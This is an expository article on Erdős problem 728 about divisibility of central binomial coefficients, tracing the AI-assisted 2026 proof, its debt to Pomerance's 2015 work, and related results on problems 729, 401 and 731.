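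Price's usual method also involves little human mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine, he asks a chatbot for a solution, has a fresh copy of the chatbot check it, and repeats this until a solution looks workable. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the final result. AI companies have built software that automates the same kind of loop.

People chose the problem, worded the prompts and decided when to run Aristotle. The forum's objections were probably the most important human contribution, because without them Barreto would have had little reason to ask for more than the proof of 4 January.

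## What was already known

Nobody has found a solution to problem 728 from before January 2026, but most of the proof was already in print. Kummer's theorem dates from 1852, and the choice n = 2m, a = m+k, b = m comes from the 1975 paper that posed the question. The rest of the proof handles large primes, shows that m rarely has too few carries or a spike, and uses the interval bound. Most of this appears in a simpler setting in Carl Pomerance's 2015 article.

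### Dividing by a single number

Pomerance recalled in a seminar talk (Pomerance 2026, *Problems and Results in Combinatorial Number Theory*) that his article grew out of a student presentation that mentioned the Catalan numbers. Since m+1 always divides C(2m,m), he wondered whether m+k always divides it for some other k.

For any k ≥ 2, m+k does not always divide C(2m,m). Let p be a prime factor of k and let m = p^j − k, with j large enough to make m positive. Then m has at most j digits in base p and its last digit is 0, so adding m to itself produces at most j−1 carries. But m+k = p^j, which divides C(2m,m) only if there are at least j carries. For example, with k = 2 and j = 3, m is 6, and 8 doesn't divide C(12,6) = 924.

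These failures are rare, though. The article's second theorem is that for each fixed k ≥ 1, m+k divides C(2m,m) for almost all m.

To prove it, Pomerance compares the carry count κ_p(m) with the exponent of p in m+k. For primes p ≥ 2k, the last digits of m produce enough carries for every m. For each smaller prime, he takes all m up to a large number x, lets D be the largest number of base-p digits among them, and sets a cutoff of D/(5 log D). If m+k has more factors of p than C(2m,m), then either the carry count is at most the cutoff or the exponent of p in m+k is above it.

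Few m have so few carries. A number with at most D/(5 log D) carries has at most that many digits of p/2 or more. There are at most 2D^(D/(5 log D)) = 2e^(D/5) ways to choose the places of these large digits, and each choice allows at most (2p/3)^D strings of digits. Out of all p^D strings, the share is therefore at most

2e^(D/5)·(2/3)^D < 2e^(−D/5),

because log(3/2) is about 0.405, which is more than 2/5. Few m have a spike either, since only about one m in p^j makes m+k a multiple of p^j. Both shares tend to 0 as x grows, and for a fixed k there are only finitely many primes below 2k to add up.

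For x = 10¹⁰⁰ and p = 2, D is 333 and the cutoff is about 11.5. Fewer than one m in 10²⁸ has 11 or fewer 1s in its binary expansion, while m+k is a multiple of 2¹² for about one m in 4,096. So almost all of the possible failures come from spikes.

Pomerance described his results as "not particularly deep", though apparently new.

### The exercise

After the proof, Pomerance remarks that the argument isn't difficult to amend to cover the whole product (m+1)(m+2)···(m+k), again for fixed k and almost all m. In his 2026 note, he says he left this as an exercise in the earlier article.

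One way to do the exercise is to lower the cutoff for spikes and keep the one for carries. If each of the k numbers has at most D/(5k log D) factors of p, their product has at most D/(5 log D), which is fewer than the number of carries. Spikes above the lower cutoff are more common, but for a fixed k they still become rare as x grows. The primes above 2k are not a problem here either.

Since C(m+k,k) divides the product, it also divides C(2m,m) for almost all m. So for any fixed gap k, the exercise already shows that the 1975 fraction is a whole number in infinitely many cases. Problem 728 requires more, because its gap has to exceed c log n.

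The article adds that k can grow with x if it grows slowly enough, but gives no rate. In the solution above, k can be as large as a small constant times log x/(log log x)², slightly less than the problem needs. The solutions to Erdős's 1968 problem had already reached a small multiple of log m, but because of the factors of 2, no argument about the product can go beyond about 1.44 log m.

### From the exercise to problem 728

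The interval bound removes this obstacle. The exponent of p in C(m+k,k) is at most V_p(m,k), the highest exponent of p in any one of m+1, ..., m+k, so there is no need to lower the cutoff for spikes.

In fact, Pomerance's counts from 2015 then work almost unchanged, even with k = ⌊c log x⌋. His bound for the number of m up to x with too few carries, added up over all primes up to 2k, is

6k²·x^(1 − 1/(5 log(2k))).

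For spikes, each prime now has k numbers to check instead of one. There are at most k primes up to 2k, so the number of m with a spike is at most

2k²·x^(1 − 1/(5 log D)),

where D is now the number of binary digits, the largest value it takes for any prime. Divided by x, both bounds tend to 0 for every constant c. When c = 1 and log x = 6,000, each is below 1 in 10⁴⁶. The AI proof's own estimates only put the share of bad m below one in a million at that size, because that proof demands many more carries than it needs.

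So the 2015 article and the interval bound together give the theorem. The interval bound isn't a deep addition. It is equivalent to the statement that C(m+k,k) divides the least common multiple of m+1, ..., m+k, and this follows from a standard integral:

1/(k·C(m+k,k)) = ∫₀¹ x^m (1−x)^(k−1) dx.

The integral of x^m(1−x)^(k−1) from 0 to 1 equals 1/(k·C(m+k,k)). Expanding (1−x)^(k−1) and integrating each term gives a sum of whole-number multiples of 1/(m+1), 1/(m+2), ..., 1/(m+k), which can be written as a fraction whose denominator is the least common multiple of m+1, m+2, ..., m+k. Hence k·C(m+k,k) divides that least common multiple, and so does C(m+k,k). For m = 6 and k = 3, the integral is 1/252, and 252 divides 504, the least common multiple of 7, 8 and 9.

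| Ingredient | Where it appeared earlier | What the 2026 proof changes |
|---|---|---|
| Carries determine the exponents | Kummer, 1852 | nothing |
| n = 2m, a = m+k, b = m | the 1975 paper | keeps the factor k!, so the gap can be larger |
| Primes above 2k cause no difficulty | Pomerance, for one number m+k | treats k numbers at once |
| Few m have too few carries | Pomerance, for a fixed set of primes | the set of primes grows with m |
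| Few m have a spike | Pomerance, for one number m+k | treats k numbers at once |
| Interval bound | follows from a standard integral | combines it with the counts of carries and spikes |

Sothanaphan names two differences from Pomerance's theorem. In the new result, k grows like log m instead of staying fixed, and the divisor is the binomial coefficient C(m+k,k) instead of m+k. Both changes had precedents, since the 1968 solutions let k grow with m and the exercise covers C(m+k,k) for fixed k.

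The combination is new. It matters most for large constants c, where products can't work in this family and no known earlier result gives solutions.

### Powers of m, and numbers with few carries

Several other papers study the divisors of C(2m,m), but none contains the theorem. Pomerance cites an early example from 1979, when Heiko Harborth showed that, for any fixed k, almost all entries C(n,j) of Pascal's triangle are divisible by n(n−1)···(n−k+1). This result covers typical entries in the whole triangle, whereas problem 728 leads to the middle column, C(2m,m).

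The case k = 0, where m itself must divide C(2m,m), is quite different from k ≥ 1. Suppose m has a prime factor p larger than √(2m). Then m = cp with c below p/2, so the base-p digits of m are c and 0. Doubling m produces no carry, so p doesn't divide C(2m,m), and so neither does m. This is why 10 doesn't divide C(20,10) = 184,756, although 11 does. Numbers with such a prime factor make up about 69 per cent of all numbers, so at most about 31 per cent of m can divide C(2m,m). Pomerance conjectured that a positive share do.

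Ford and Konyagin (2019) proved this conjecture in *Divisibility of the Central Binomial Coefficient* and extended it to powers. For every fixed ℓ, the numbers m for which m^ℓ divides C(2m,m) have a positive density, about 0.114 for ℓ = 1 and 0.0032 for ℓ = 2. Large primes are the hard part of their proof, whereas in problem 728 the divisibility condition holds automatically for large primes. The two proofs overlap somewhat in their treatment of small primes, where Ford and Konyagin also count digit strings to show that a shortage of carries is rare.

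Another group of papers looks for m with few carries, the opposite of what problem 728 requires. These papers approach Ronald Graham's question of whether C(2m,m) has no factor in common with 105 for infinitely many m. The 1975 paper answered the corresponding question for any two odd primes, by a construction that Bloom and Croot (2025), in *Integers with small digits in multiple bases*, illustrate with 3 and 5. Start with 3¹², which is a 1 followed by twelve 0s in base 3. In base 5 it is 114001231, where the digits 4 and 3 are too large. Adding smaller powers of 3 removes the large digits from left to right, and the end result is

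551,406 = 3¹² + 3⁹ + 3⁵ + 3³ + 3² + 3.

The number m = 551,406 is 1001000101110 in base 3 and 120121111 in base 5. Doubling it produces no carry in either base, so neither 3 nor 5 divides C(2m,m).

With three or more primes, correcting a digit in one base can spoil digits in the others, and nobody knows how to avoid every carry. In *On a conjecture of Graham on the p-divisibility of central binomial coefficients* (2023), Croot, Mousavi and Schmidt show that the number of carries can still be kept small. Given a small ε > 0 and r primes that are large enough in terms of r and ε, they prove that infinitely many m have at most ε log m/log p carries in each base p, compared with the usual half of log m/log p. Bloom and Croot removed the dependence on ε. For three primes, it is enough that each is at least 10⁹⁴, so the result does not cover 3, 5 and 7.

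These results don't help with problem 728, and its proof doesn't help with Graham's question. Numbers with few carries in several bases are extremely rare, so Croot and his co-authors have to build them block by block, using Fourier analysis to control the digits. Problem 728 needs numbers with many carries, which are typical, so its proof only has to count the exceptions.

### The search for an earlier solution

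After the second AI proof, the forum user KoishiChan searched the literature for an earlier solution. KoishiChan had often found one for other problems that AI systems appeared to have solved first, but this time found nothing. Sothanaphan points out that an earlier solution may still exist, since no search can rule that out. Quanta Magazine also reported in August 2026 that nobody had found one.

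In his January post on the solution, Tao wrote that the result was new as far as anyone knew, but that people had found similar results with similar proofs. On 5 March he added a note saying that the methods were very similar to those in Pomerance's article. He still credited the AI proof with being the first to address the problem explicitly. The community's list of AI contributions to Erdős problems records the proof as a full solution by arguments similar to earlier ones.

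Forum participants had also asked Pomerance. According to Sothanaphan, Pomerance replied on 11 January, five days after the second Lean proof, that modifying his 2015 argument should give a similar result. He proposed the interval bound as the extra lemma. He then wrote the note with his own, stronger theorems.

In his June talk, Pomerance said that a group using AI had rediscovered his paper and begun improving it. Had it been a student, he would have cheered them on, but "I didn't want to be bested by a machine." Boris Alexeev then gave Pomerance's new proof to an AI system, which found errors in it. (The talk places the rediscovery in the previous fall, but Sothanaphan's dated account puts the exchange in January, which fits the dates of the proofs.)

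None of these people disputes that the theorem was new or says that the method was. It is less clear whether GPT-5.2 Pro worked out the method itself or adapted it from its training data. The proof isn't a copy of the 2015 article, since it uses separate thresholds for carries and spikes and a different estimate for the digits. But counting digits and excluding rare cases are standard techniques, so these differences are weak evidence of where the idea came from.

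The result was also typical of AI solutions at the time. In another January post, Tao wrote that the more of a solution AI had produced, the less difficult or novel it tended to be. The fully autonomous solutions were short and mostly followed a standard technique, and people had found very similar results in the literature for many of them. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* likewise reports that many AI solutions to Erdős problems proved less original than they first appeared. The exception it gives is problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, where GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have used a method new to problems of that kind.

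Tao's two January assessments describe AI mathematics at the start of 2026. By the end of that year, AI systems had proved much deeper results. In May, one disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, and Quanta Magazine calls that disproof the first historically significant proof by an AI model.

### Did anyone try?

Problem 728 may have stayed open for fifty years because it was hard or because nobody worked on it. Tao thought its wording helped explain why there was no earlier solution. Anyone who read the question literally could answer it in a line and move on. The website's label "open" meant little more than that someone had looked for a published solution and not found one.

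Pomerance's 2015 article is good evidence for this explanation. It cites the 1975 paper for its result on two primes, so he knew the paper that contains the question. He had most of the proof and remarked that k could grow, but the article doesn't mention the question. After forum members put a clear version to him in January 2026, he saw within days how to adapt his argument.

His quick reply doesn't show how long he would have needed without the AI proof, because by then he knew that the answer was yes and that a short proof existed. But the missing step was a lemma with a proof of a few lines, and he had already done the harder counting eleven years earlier. The fifty-year gap is therefore weak evidence that the problem was difficult. A specialist who had met the repaired question in 2015 would probably have solved it.

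## How large the gap can be, and two companion problems

Problem 728 only asks for gaps that exceed every constant multiple of log n, but the counting argument still works for much larger ones. Its tightest requirement concerns carries in the largest prime bases, where m has the fewest digits. As before, the share of the numbers m from M to 2M with too few large digits for some prime up to 2k is at most about

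2k·exp(−0.0375·log M/log(2k)).

For this to tend to 0, log(2k) has to stay below 0.0375·log M/log(2k). Multiplying by log(2k) and taking square roots gives log(2k) < 0.19·√(log M), so k can be as large as exp(c√(log M)) for a small constant c. Sothanaphan credits this observation to Terence Tao.

The threshold for spikes also has to rise, since far more numbers after m might now contain one. Sothanaphan lets t grow like √(log M) instead of log log M. In the largest bases, m still has about √(log M)/c digits, so for small c the carry threshold stays above the spike threshold.

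The function exp(c√(log m)) grows faster than any power of log m and more slowly than any power of m. At m = 10¹⁰⁰, for example, log m is about 230, while exp(0.8√(log m)) is about 187,000.

### Two theorems for almost all m

In the note he wrote after seeing the AI proof, Pomerance worked out how far this goes. For almost all m:

- C(m+k,k) divides C(2m,m) for every k up to exp(c√(log m)), where c is any constant below √(log 2) ≈ 0.833
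- the whole product (m+1)(m+2)···(m+k) divides C(2m,m) for every k up to c log m, where c is any constant below 1/log 4 ≈ 0.721.

Pomerance proves the result for C(m+k,k) with c = 0.8 and remarks that any constant below √(log 2) would do. The 0.8 comes from the same calculation as before with better estimates. He shows that the share of m up to x with very few carries in base p is at most x^(−(2/3)/log p). The sum of these bounds over the primes up to 2k is small enough when (log k)² is less than (2/3)·log x, and c = 0.8 meets this condition because 0.8² = 0.64 is less than 2/3. The 2/3 is a convenient value just below log 2 ≈ 0.693.

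Where does log 2 come from? In a large prime base, about half the columns carry when m is added to itself. If m has L digits, the chance that almost none of them carry is therefore about 2^(−L), as with L coin tosses. For primes near 2k, L is log m/log(2k), so the expected number of bad primes is at most about

2k·2^(−log m/log(2k)),

which tends to 0 when log(2k) is below c√(log m) for some c < √(log 2).

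Sothanaphan obtained both theorems with the same constants, in an appendix that ChatGPT drafted and he checked. The proof treats the carries as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one.

### Carries as a two-state chain

Choose the digits of m at random and add m to itself in an odd prime base p. Each column has two possible states, carry or no carry. The (p−1)/2 largest digits always produce a carry, and the middle digit does so only if one comes in, so the chance of a carry is

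- (p−1)/(2p) after a column without a carry
- (p+1)/(2p) after a column with one.

For p = 3 these chances are 1/3 and 2/3. Carries therefore tend to come in runs, and so do columns without carries. The chance that a column does the same as the one before it is (p+1)/(2p), whether that means carrying or not carrying, so in the long run half the columns carry. In base 2 there is no middle digit, so each column carries with probability 1/2, independently of the others.

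The proof also needs to know how rarely the number of carries falls far below half. The weighting trick from the Chernoff bound works again. Give each string of L digits the weight w^S, where S is its number of carries and w is a number between 0 and 1. Because the chance of a carry depends on the previous column, the average weight is no longer a simple power. It comes from multiplying together L copies of a 2×2 matrix,

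| | Next column: no carry | Next column: carry |
|---|---|---|
| No carry now | (p+1)/(2p) | w·(p−1)/(2p) |
| Carry now | (p−1)/(2p) | w·(p+1)/(2p) |

and it grows or shrinks like the L-th power of the matrix's largest eigenvalue. When p is large, all four chances are close to 1/2 and the eigenvalue is close to (1+w)/2, the same as for coin tosses. With w = (1−δ)/(1+δ), this shows that the chance of at most (1−δ)L/2 carries is roughly e^(−I(δ)L), where

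I(δ) = ½·((1−δ)·log(1−δ) + (1+δ)·log(1+δ)).

As δ approaches 1, we ask for fewer carries, and I(δ) approaches log 2. For each fixed small prime the rate is different but still positive, which is enough because m has many digits in a small base.

### A surplus at every small prime

At a small prime, the carry count of m usually far exceeds the highest exponent. Sothanaphan uses this surplus to prove a general theorem, which he applies to several problems.

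**Theorem.** There are constants c₁, c₂ > 0 such that, for almost all m, the following holds for every k ≤ exp(c₁√(log m)). For every prime p ≤ 2k, the exponent of p in C(2m,m) exceeds its exponent in C(m+k,k) by at least c₂·log m/log p. For every prime p > 2k, the exponent of p in C(2m,m) is at least its exponent in C(m+k,k).

In the sharper version, a larger c₂ requires a smaller c₁. For any δ between 0 and 1, c₂ can be (1−δ)/2 as long as c₁ is below √I(δ). With c₂ = 1/4, half the usual number of carries is left over, and c₁ has to be below about 0.36. If the size of the surplus doesn't matter, c₁ can approach √(log 2). If k is only a multiple of log m, any positive c₁ is enough, and c₂ can be as close to 1/2 as we like.

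The theorem on the product (m+1)···(m+k) follows from this. That product is C(m+k,k) times k!, so the surplus at each prime must cover the factors of p in k!. There are fewer than k/(p−1) of them. For k = c log m, it is enough that

c/(p−1) < 1/(2 log p), or c < (p−1)/(2 log p).

For p = 2 this limit is 0.721, and it rises with p. Primes above k cause no difficulty because they don't divide k!.

The Markov chain is useful here because of the prime 3. The original proof counted only the digits that are certain to carry, which in base 3 are a third of all digits. The next table shows the limits on c from each way of counting.

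| Prime p | Digits certain to carry | Limit on c from those digits | Limit on c when half the columns carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.721 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.607 | 0.910 |
| 5 | 2/5 | 0.994 | 1.243 |
| 7 | 3/7 | 1.321 | 1.542 |

Counting only the digits that are certain to carry would give a limit of just 0.607 from the prime 3. Pomerance gets a higher limit, without a Markov chain, by grouping the base-3 digits in threes. Doubling a random group produces an average of 1/3 + 4/9 + 13/27 = 34/27 carries even if no carry enters from the right, or about 0.42 per digit. This raises the limit from the prime 3 to 0.764, just high enough that the prime 2 still sets the overall limit. The theorem on C(m+k,k) doesn't need this grouping because the difficult primes there are large, and for large primes almost half of all digits are certain to carry.

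### Why 0.721 is best possible

The binary inequality from 1968 already suggested that no constant above 1/log 4 works for the product, and the prime 2 also gives a short proof. If the product divides C(2m,m), then so does k!, and counting factors of 2 with binary digit sums gives

k − s_2(k) ≤ s_2(m).

For m = 1,000,000, which has seven 1s in binary, this already fails at k = 10, because 10! has eight factors of 2. It also fails for every larger k, since k! is then a multiple of 10!.

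Among the numbers below 2^L, the average number of binary 1s is L/2 and the variance is L/4. By Chebyshev's inequality, the share with more than (1/2+ε)L 1s is at most 1/(4ε²L), which tends to 0 as L grows. So for any fixed ε > 0, almost all m have at most (1/2+ε)·log₂ m binary 1s. If k = c log m with c > 1/log 4, we can choose ε small enough that k − s_2(k) exceeds this bound for all large m, because s_2(k) is at most of order log log m. The product then fails to divide C(2m,m) for almost all m.

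The limit of 0.721 applies to the choice n = 2m, a = m+k, b = m. With other choices of a and b, a!b! can divide n! with a larger gap. In the paper on problem 400 mentioned earlier, Li proves that for almost all n the largest possible gap is at least (3/log 12 − ε)·log n, or about 1.207 log n. For every large n, this gap is at most log₂ n, or about 1.443 log n, plus a term of order log log n.

The limits in the last column of the table help explain the number 1.207. When a and b have typical digits, the prime 2 limits the gap to 0.721 log n and the prime 3 limits it to 0.910 log n. Li raises both limits by giving a and b long strings of the highest digit, which is 1 in base 2 and 2 in base 3. If strings of 1s take up a fraction λ₂ of the binary length of one number, the limit from the prime 2 rises to (1+λ₂)/(2 log 2). Strings of 2s that take up a fraction λ₃ of the base-3 length raise the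 limit from the prime 3 to (1+λ₃)/log 3. The construction needs λ₂ + λ₃ < 1 so that a and b can still have the required sum. The best compromise is λ₂ ≈ 0.67 and λ₃ ≈ 0.33, which makes both limits equal to 3/log 12 ≈ 1.207. This is still below 1.243, the limit from the prime 5 for typical digits.

### Problem 729: ignoring small primes

Just before the question that became problem 728, Erdős and colleagues asked whether the logarithmic bound of 1968 is due to small primes alone. For every constant c, they wanted a cutoff P and infinitely many n, each with some a and b such that a+b > n + c log n and the denominator of n!/(a!b!), in lowest terms, has no prime factor above P. The cutoff may depend on c but not on n.

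The answer is yes. According to Open-access mathematical research insights, Barreto and a forum user called Leeham proved this using ChatGPT and Aristotle, by modifying the argument for problem 728. Sothanaphan dates the solution to 10 January 2026 and derives the result from the general theorem as follows.

Use the same family, n = 2m, a = m+k and b = m, with k slightly larger than c log n. The exponent of p in n!/(a!b!) is the exponent in C(2m,m), minus the exponent in C(m+k,k), minus v_p(k!). For p > k, the last term is zero and the rest is not negative, so p doesn't appear in the denominator. For p ≤ k, the surplus is at least c₂·log m/log p, and v_p(k!) is at most about c log m/(p−1). The surplus is large enough whenever

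(p−1)/log p > c/c₂,

apart from a small margin. The left side increases without limit as p grows, so this holds for all primes above some cutoff that depends only on c.

Taking c₂ close to 1/2 makes the cutoff explicit. For c = 10, the condition is (p−1)/log p > 20. The left side is 19.6 for p = 89 and 21.0 for p = 97, so for almost all m the denominator has no prime factor above 89. The cutoff can't be lowered for typical m in this family, because at p = 89, C(2m,m) usually has about 0.111·log m factors of p, whereas k! has about 0.114·log m.

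### Problem 401: how many primes to ignore

Erdős and Graham later asked for a more precise version, now problem 401. Write p_r for the r-th prime. They wanted a function f(r) that tends to infinity, such that for infinitely many n there are a and b with a+b > n + f(r)·log n and

a!b! divides n!·2ⁿ·3ⁿ·5ⁿ···p_rⁿ.

The extra factors allow a!b! to have up to n more factors of each of the first r primes than n! has. The solution to problem 729 already gives suitable a and b once the first r primes include every prime up to the cutoff. It remains to check that n extra factors of each are enough. By Legendre's formula, the number of missing factors of p is

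(k + s_p(2m) − s_p(m) − s_p(m+k))/(p−1),

which is of order log m, far less than n. Barreto and Leeham's proof, from 11 January, uses essentially the same construction.

In the general theorem, f(r) can be any number below (q−1)/(2 log q), where q is the first prime that doesn't appear among the extra factors. With no extra primes, q is 2 and the limit is 0.721, as in the theorem on products. Allowing extra factors of 2 raises the limit to 0.910, and allowing both 2 and 3 raises it to 1.243. By the prime number theorem, the limit grows like r/2.

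As with problem 728, the original wording is unclear about how often solutions should occur. *Problem #401* reports that Sothanaphan, using ChatGPT, disproved the version requiring suitable a and b for all large n. The counterexamples are n = q^j − 1, where q is again the first prime without extra factors.

To see why they work, write a+b = n+v. Neither a nor b can be larger than n, because q^j! has more factors of q than n! does. Also,

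n!/(a!b!) = C(n+v,a)/((n+1)(n+2)···(n+v)).

The sum a+b is less than q^(j+1), so adding a and b in base q produces at most j carries, and C(n+v,a) has at most j factors of q. But n+1 = q^j already has j factors of q, so none of the numbers from n+2 to n+v can be a multiple of q. Since n+1+q is a multiple of q, v is at most q. (The bound on the page is 2q, which also suffices.) A gap of at most q is smaller than f(r)·log n once j is large enough.

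The same argument rules out the stronger version of problem 729, which asks for suitable a and b for all large n. For any cutoff P, it applies with q as the first prime above P. It doesn't apply to problem 728, because the extra k! in the numerator supplies factors of q. Problem 728 requires C(n+k,k) to divide C(n+k,a). For these n, C(n+k,k) has at most j factors of q, and C(n+k,a) may have as many.

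### Is √(log 2) also best possible?

An upper limit is harder to prove for the theorem on C(m+k,k) because the obstacles are large primes, and there are many of them. Pomerance knew of no improvement beyond √(log 2), but he showed that the range can't reach a fixed power of m for almost all m.

His argument fixes a number of digits d, takes a large prime p, and considers all m whose base-p expansion is a 1 followed by d digits below p/2. Adding m to itself produces no carry, so p doesn't divide C(2m,m). There are more than p^d/2^d such m, all smaller than 2p^d, so they make up more than one in 2^(d+1) of the numbers below 2p^d. If k = p−1, then one of m+1, ..., m+k is a multiple of p unless the last digit of m is 0. Since p doesn't divide k!, it then divides C(m+k,k). (Pomerance takes k = p, but p! contains a factor of p that cancels the one in the product (m+1)···(m+p).) The divisibility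 therefore fails at a k of about m^(1/d) for a share of m that doesn't shrink as p grows. Since d was arbitrary, the range of k has to stay below every power of m.

Sothanaphan gives a heuristic reason to expect failure much earlier. Let k = exp(c√(log m)) and look at the primes slightly above k. In these bases m has about √(log m)/c digits, so for one such prime p the chance of no carries at all is about

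exp(−(log 2/c)·√(log m)).

If there are no carries, then with a fixed positive probability the last digit of m is also large enough for one of m+1, ..., m+k to be a multiple of p. In that case p divides C(m+k,k) but not C(2m,m). There are roughly exp(c√(log m)) primes to try, apart from factors that matter less. The expected number that cause a failure is therefore about

exp((c − log 2/c)·√(log m)).

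It tends to infinity exactly when c² > log 2.

A large expected number doesn't prove that a typical m has one such prime, because a few unusual m could have a huge number of them while most have none. Ruling this out requires showing that the events for different primes are not too strongly correlated. Sothanaphan leaves his constant as "plausibly optimal".

### The least number that does not divide C(2m,m)

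The missing estimate came from another question in the 1975 paper. Erdős and his co-authors defined A(m) as the least positive integer that doesn't divide C(2m,m). For example, C(12,6) = 924 is divisible by 1, 2, 3 and 4 but not by 5, so A(6) = 5.

A(m) is always a prime power. Since A(m) doesn't divide C(2m,m), some prime p has a higher exponent in A(m) than in C(2m,m). The largest power of p dividing A(m) therefore doesn't divide C(2m,m) either. A(m) is the smallest number that doesn't divide C(2m,m), so it must equal that power of p.

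Erdős and colleagues stated that, for every fixed ε > 0 and almost all m,

exp((log m)^(1/2−ε)) < A(m) < exp((log m)^(1/2+ε)).

They thought sharper bounds wouldn't be difficult to prove, but wrote that "an asymptotic formula seems hard." Problem 731 is to find such a formula, meaning a reasonable function f with A(m)/f(m) tending to 1 for almost all m.

The answer came in June 2026 from Li (2026), in *A Resolution of Erdős Problem 731 Under Dyadic Regularity*, which proves that

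log A(m) = √(log 2·log m) + ¼·log log m + O(1),

where the last term needs some care. It means that for any function ω(m) that tends to infinity, however slowly, the error is at most ω(m) for almost all m. At m = 10¹⁰⁰, Li's formula for the typical size gives about 1.5 million.

The heuristic behind the formula counts the primes up to y = e^u that don't divide C(2m,m). Near u = s, where s = √(log 2·log m), the expected number of these primes is about e^(2(u−s))/(2s). It equals 1 when u = s + ½·log(2s), which is s + ¼·log log m plus a constant. Zeraoulia Rafik had posted this calculation on the problem's forum in April.

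Li supplies the proof that the heuristic lacked. Li replaces the count of missing primes with a smoothed version, then uses Fourier analysis and an inequality called the large sieve to show that the variance of the smoothed count is at most a constant times its average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the smoothed count is therefore rarely zero when its average is large. Li also proves that no reasonable f exists, if "reasonable" means that the ratio of any two values of f between X and 2X tends to 1 as X grows. Within every such range, A(m) itself varies by more than a fixed factor for a positive share of the m. Aristotle and Li produced a Lean proof of both results.

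### From A(m) to the range of gaps

Li's theorem also settles whether √(log 2) is optimal. The following deduction uses only Kummer's theorem and Li's estimates, but it appears in neither Li's paper nor Sothanaphan's.

Suppose A(m) = p^j and p doesn't divide m. Let r be the remainder when m is divided by p^j, and set k = p^j − r. Since r isn't 0, k is smaller than A(m). In base p, the numbers formed by the last j digits of m and of k add up to p^j. Since p doesn't divide m, the last digit of m isn't 0, so the last column of m + k adds up to p and carries. In each of the next j−1 columns, the two digits add up to p−1, and the incoming carry makes p. So there are at least j carries, and p^j divides C(m+k,k). But p^j doesn't divide C(2m,m), so the divisibility fails at a gap smaller than A(m).

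For m = 6, we have p^j = 5 and r = 1, so k = 4. Indeed, C(10,4) = 210 is a multiple of 5, but C(12,6) = 924 is not.

The condition that p doesn't divide m is necessary. For m = 3, the central binomial coefficient is 20 and A(3) = 3, which divides m. The coefficients C(4,1) = 4, C(5,2) = 10 and C(6,3) = 20 all divide 20, so the range reaches A(m).

But such exceptions have density 0. Li shows that prime powers with an exponent of 2 or more are very rarely the first to fail, so A(m) is a prime p for almost all m. It remains to show that p rarely divides m. By Li's formula, A(m) lies between F/T and FT for almost all m near a large X, where F is the typical size of A(m) near X and T can grow as slowly as we like. There are at most a constant times t/log t primes between t and 2t, and each divides at most about one in t of the numbers near X, so together they divide at most a share of order 1/log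 t. Going from F/T to FT takes about 2·log₂ T doublings, and log t is close to √(log 2·log X) throughout, so the total share tends to 0. This means almost no m have a prime factor in that interval, and so A(m) rarely divides m.

So for almost all m, C(m+k,k) fails to divide C(2m,m) for some k < A(m). If c is above √(log 2), A(m) is smaller than exp(c√(log m)) for almost all m, because the extra ¼·log log m is negligible next to √(log m). Sothanaphan's heuristic therefore gives the right answer. For almost all m, the divisibility holds for every k up to exp(c√(log m)) when c is below √(log 2), and fails for at least one such k when c is above it.

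### Exceptional m and larger gaps

Problem 728 asks for infinitely many solutions. The theorems show that, for any c below √(log 2), infinitely many solutions have a gap as large as exp(c√(log n)). They don't rule out larger gaps occurring infinitely often, so √(log 2) is not known to be a limit for this problem.

One reason is that divisibility can hold again after it first fails. For m = 6, it fails at k = 4 but holds at k = 5, and Li's theorem only limits where the first failure comes. Also, a set of density 0 can still be infinite, so infinitely many exceptional m might allow every gap up to a much larger size. Finally, the choice n = 2m, a = m+k, b = m is only one way to look for solutions. Li's work on problem 400 shows that other choices can do better for divisibility without the k! factor.

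For the product (m+1)···(m+k), the prime 2 limits k to about 1.44 log m for every large m. Pomerance and Sothanaphan do not prove a comparable limit for C(m+k,k). The upper limits a, b ≤ (1−ε)n, which later readers added to exclude the easy solutions, only keep the gap from exceeding (1−2ε)n. That is vastly larger than exp(0.833√(log n)), and these results leave open what happens between the two.
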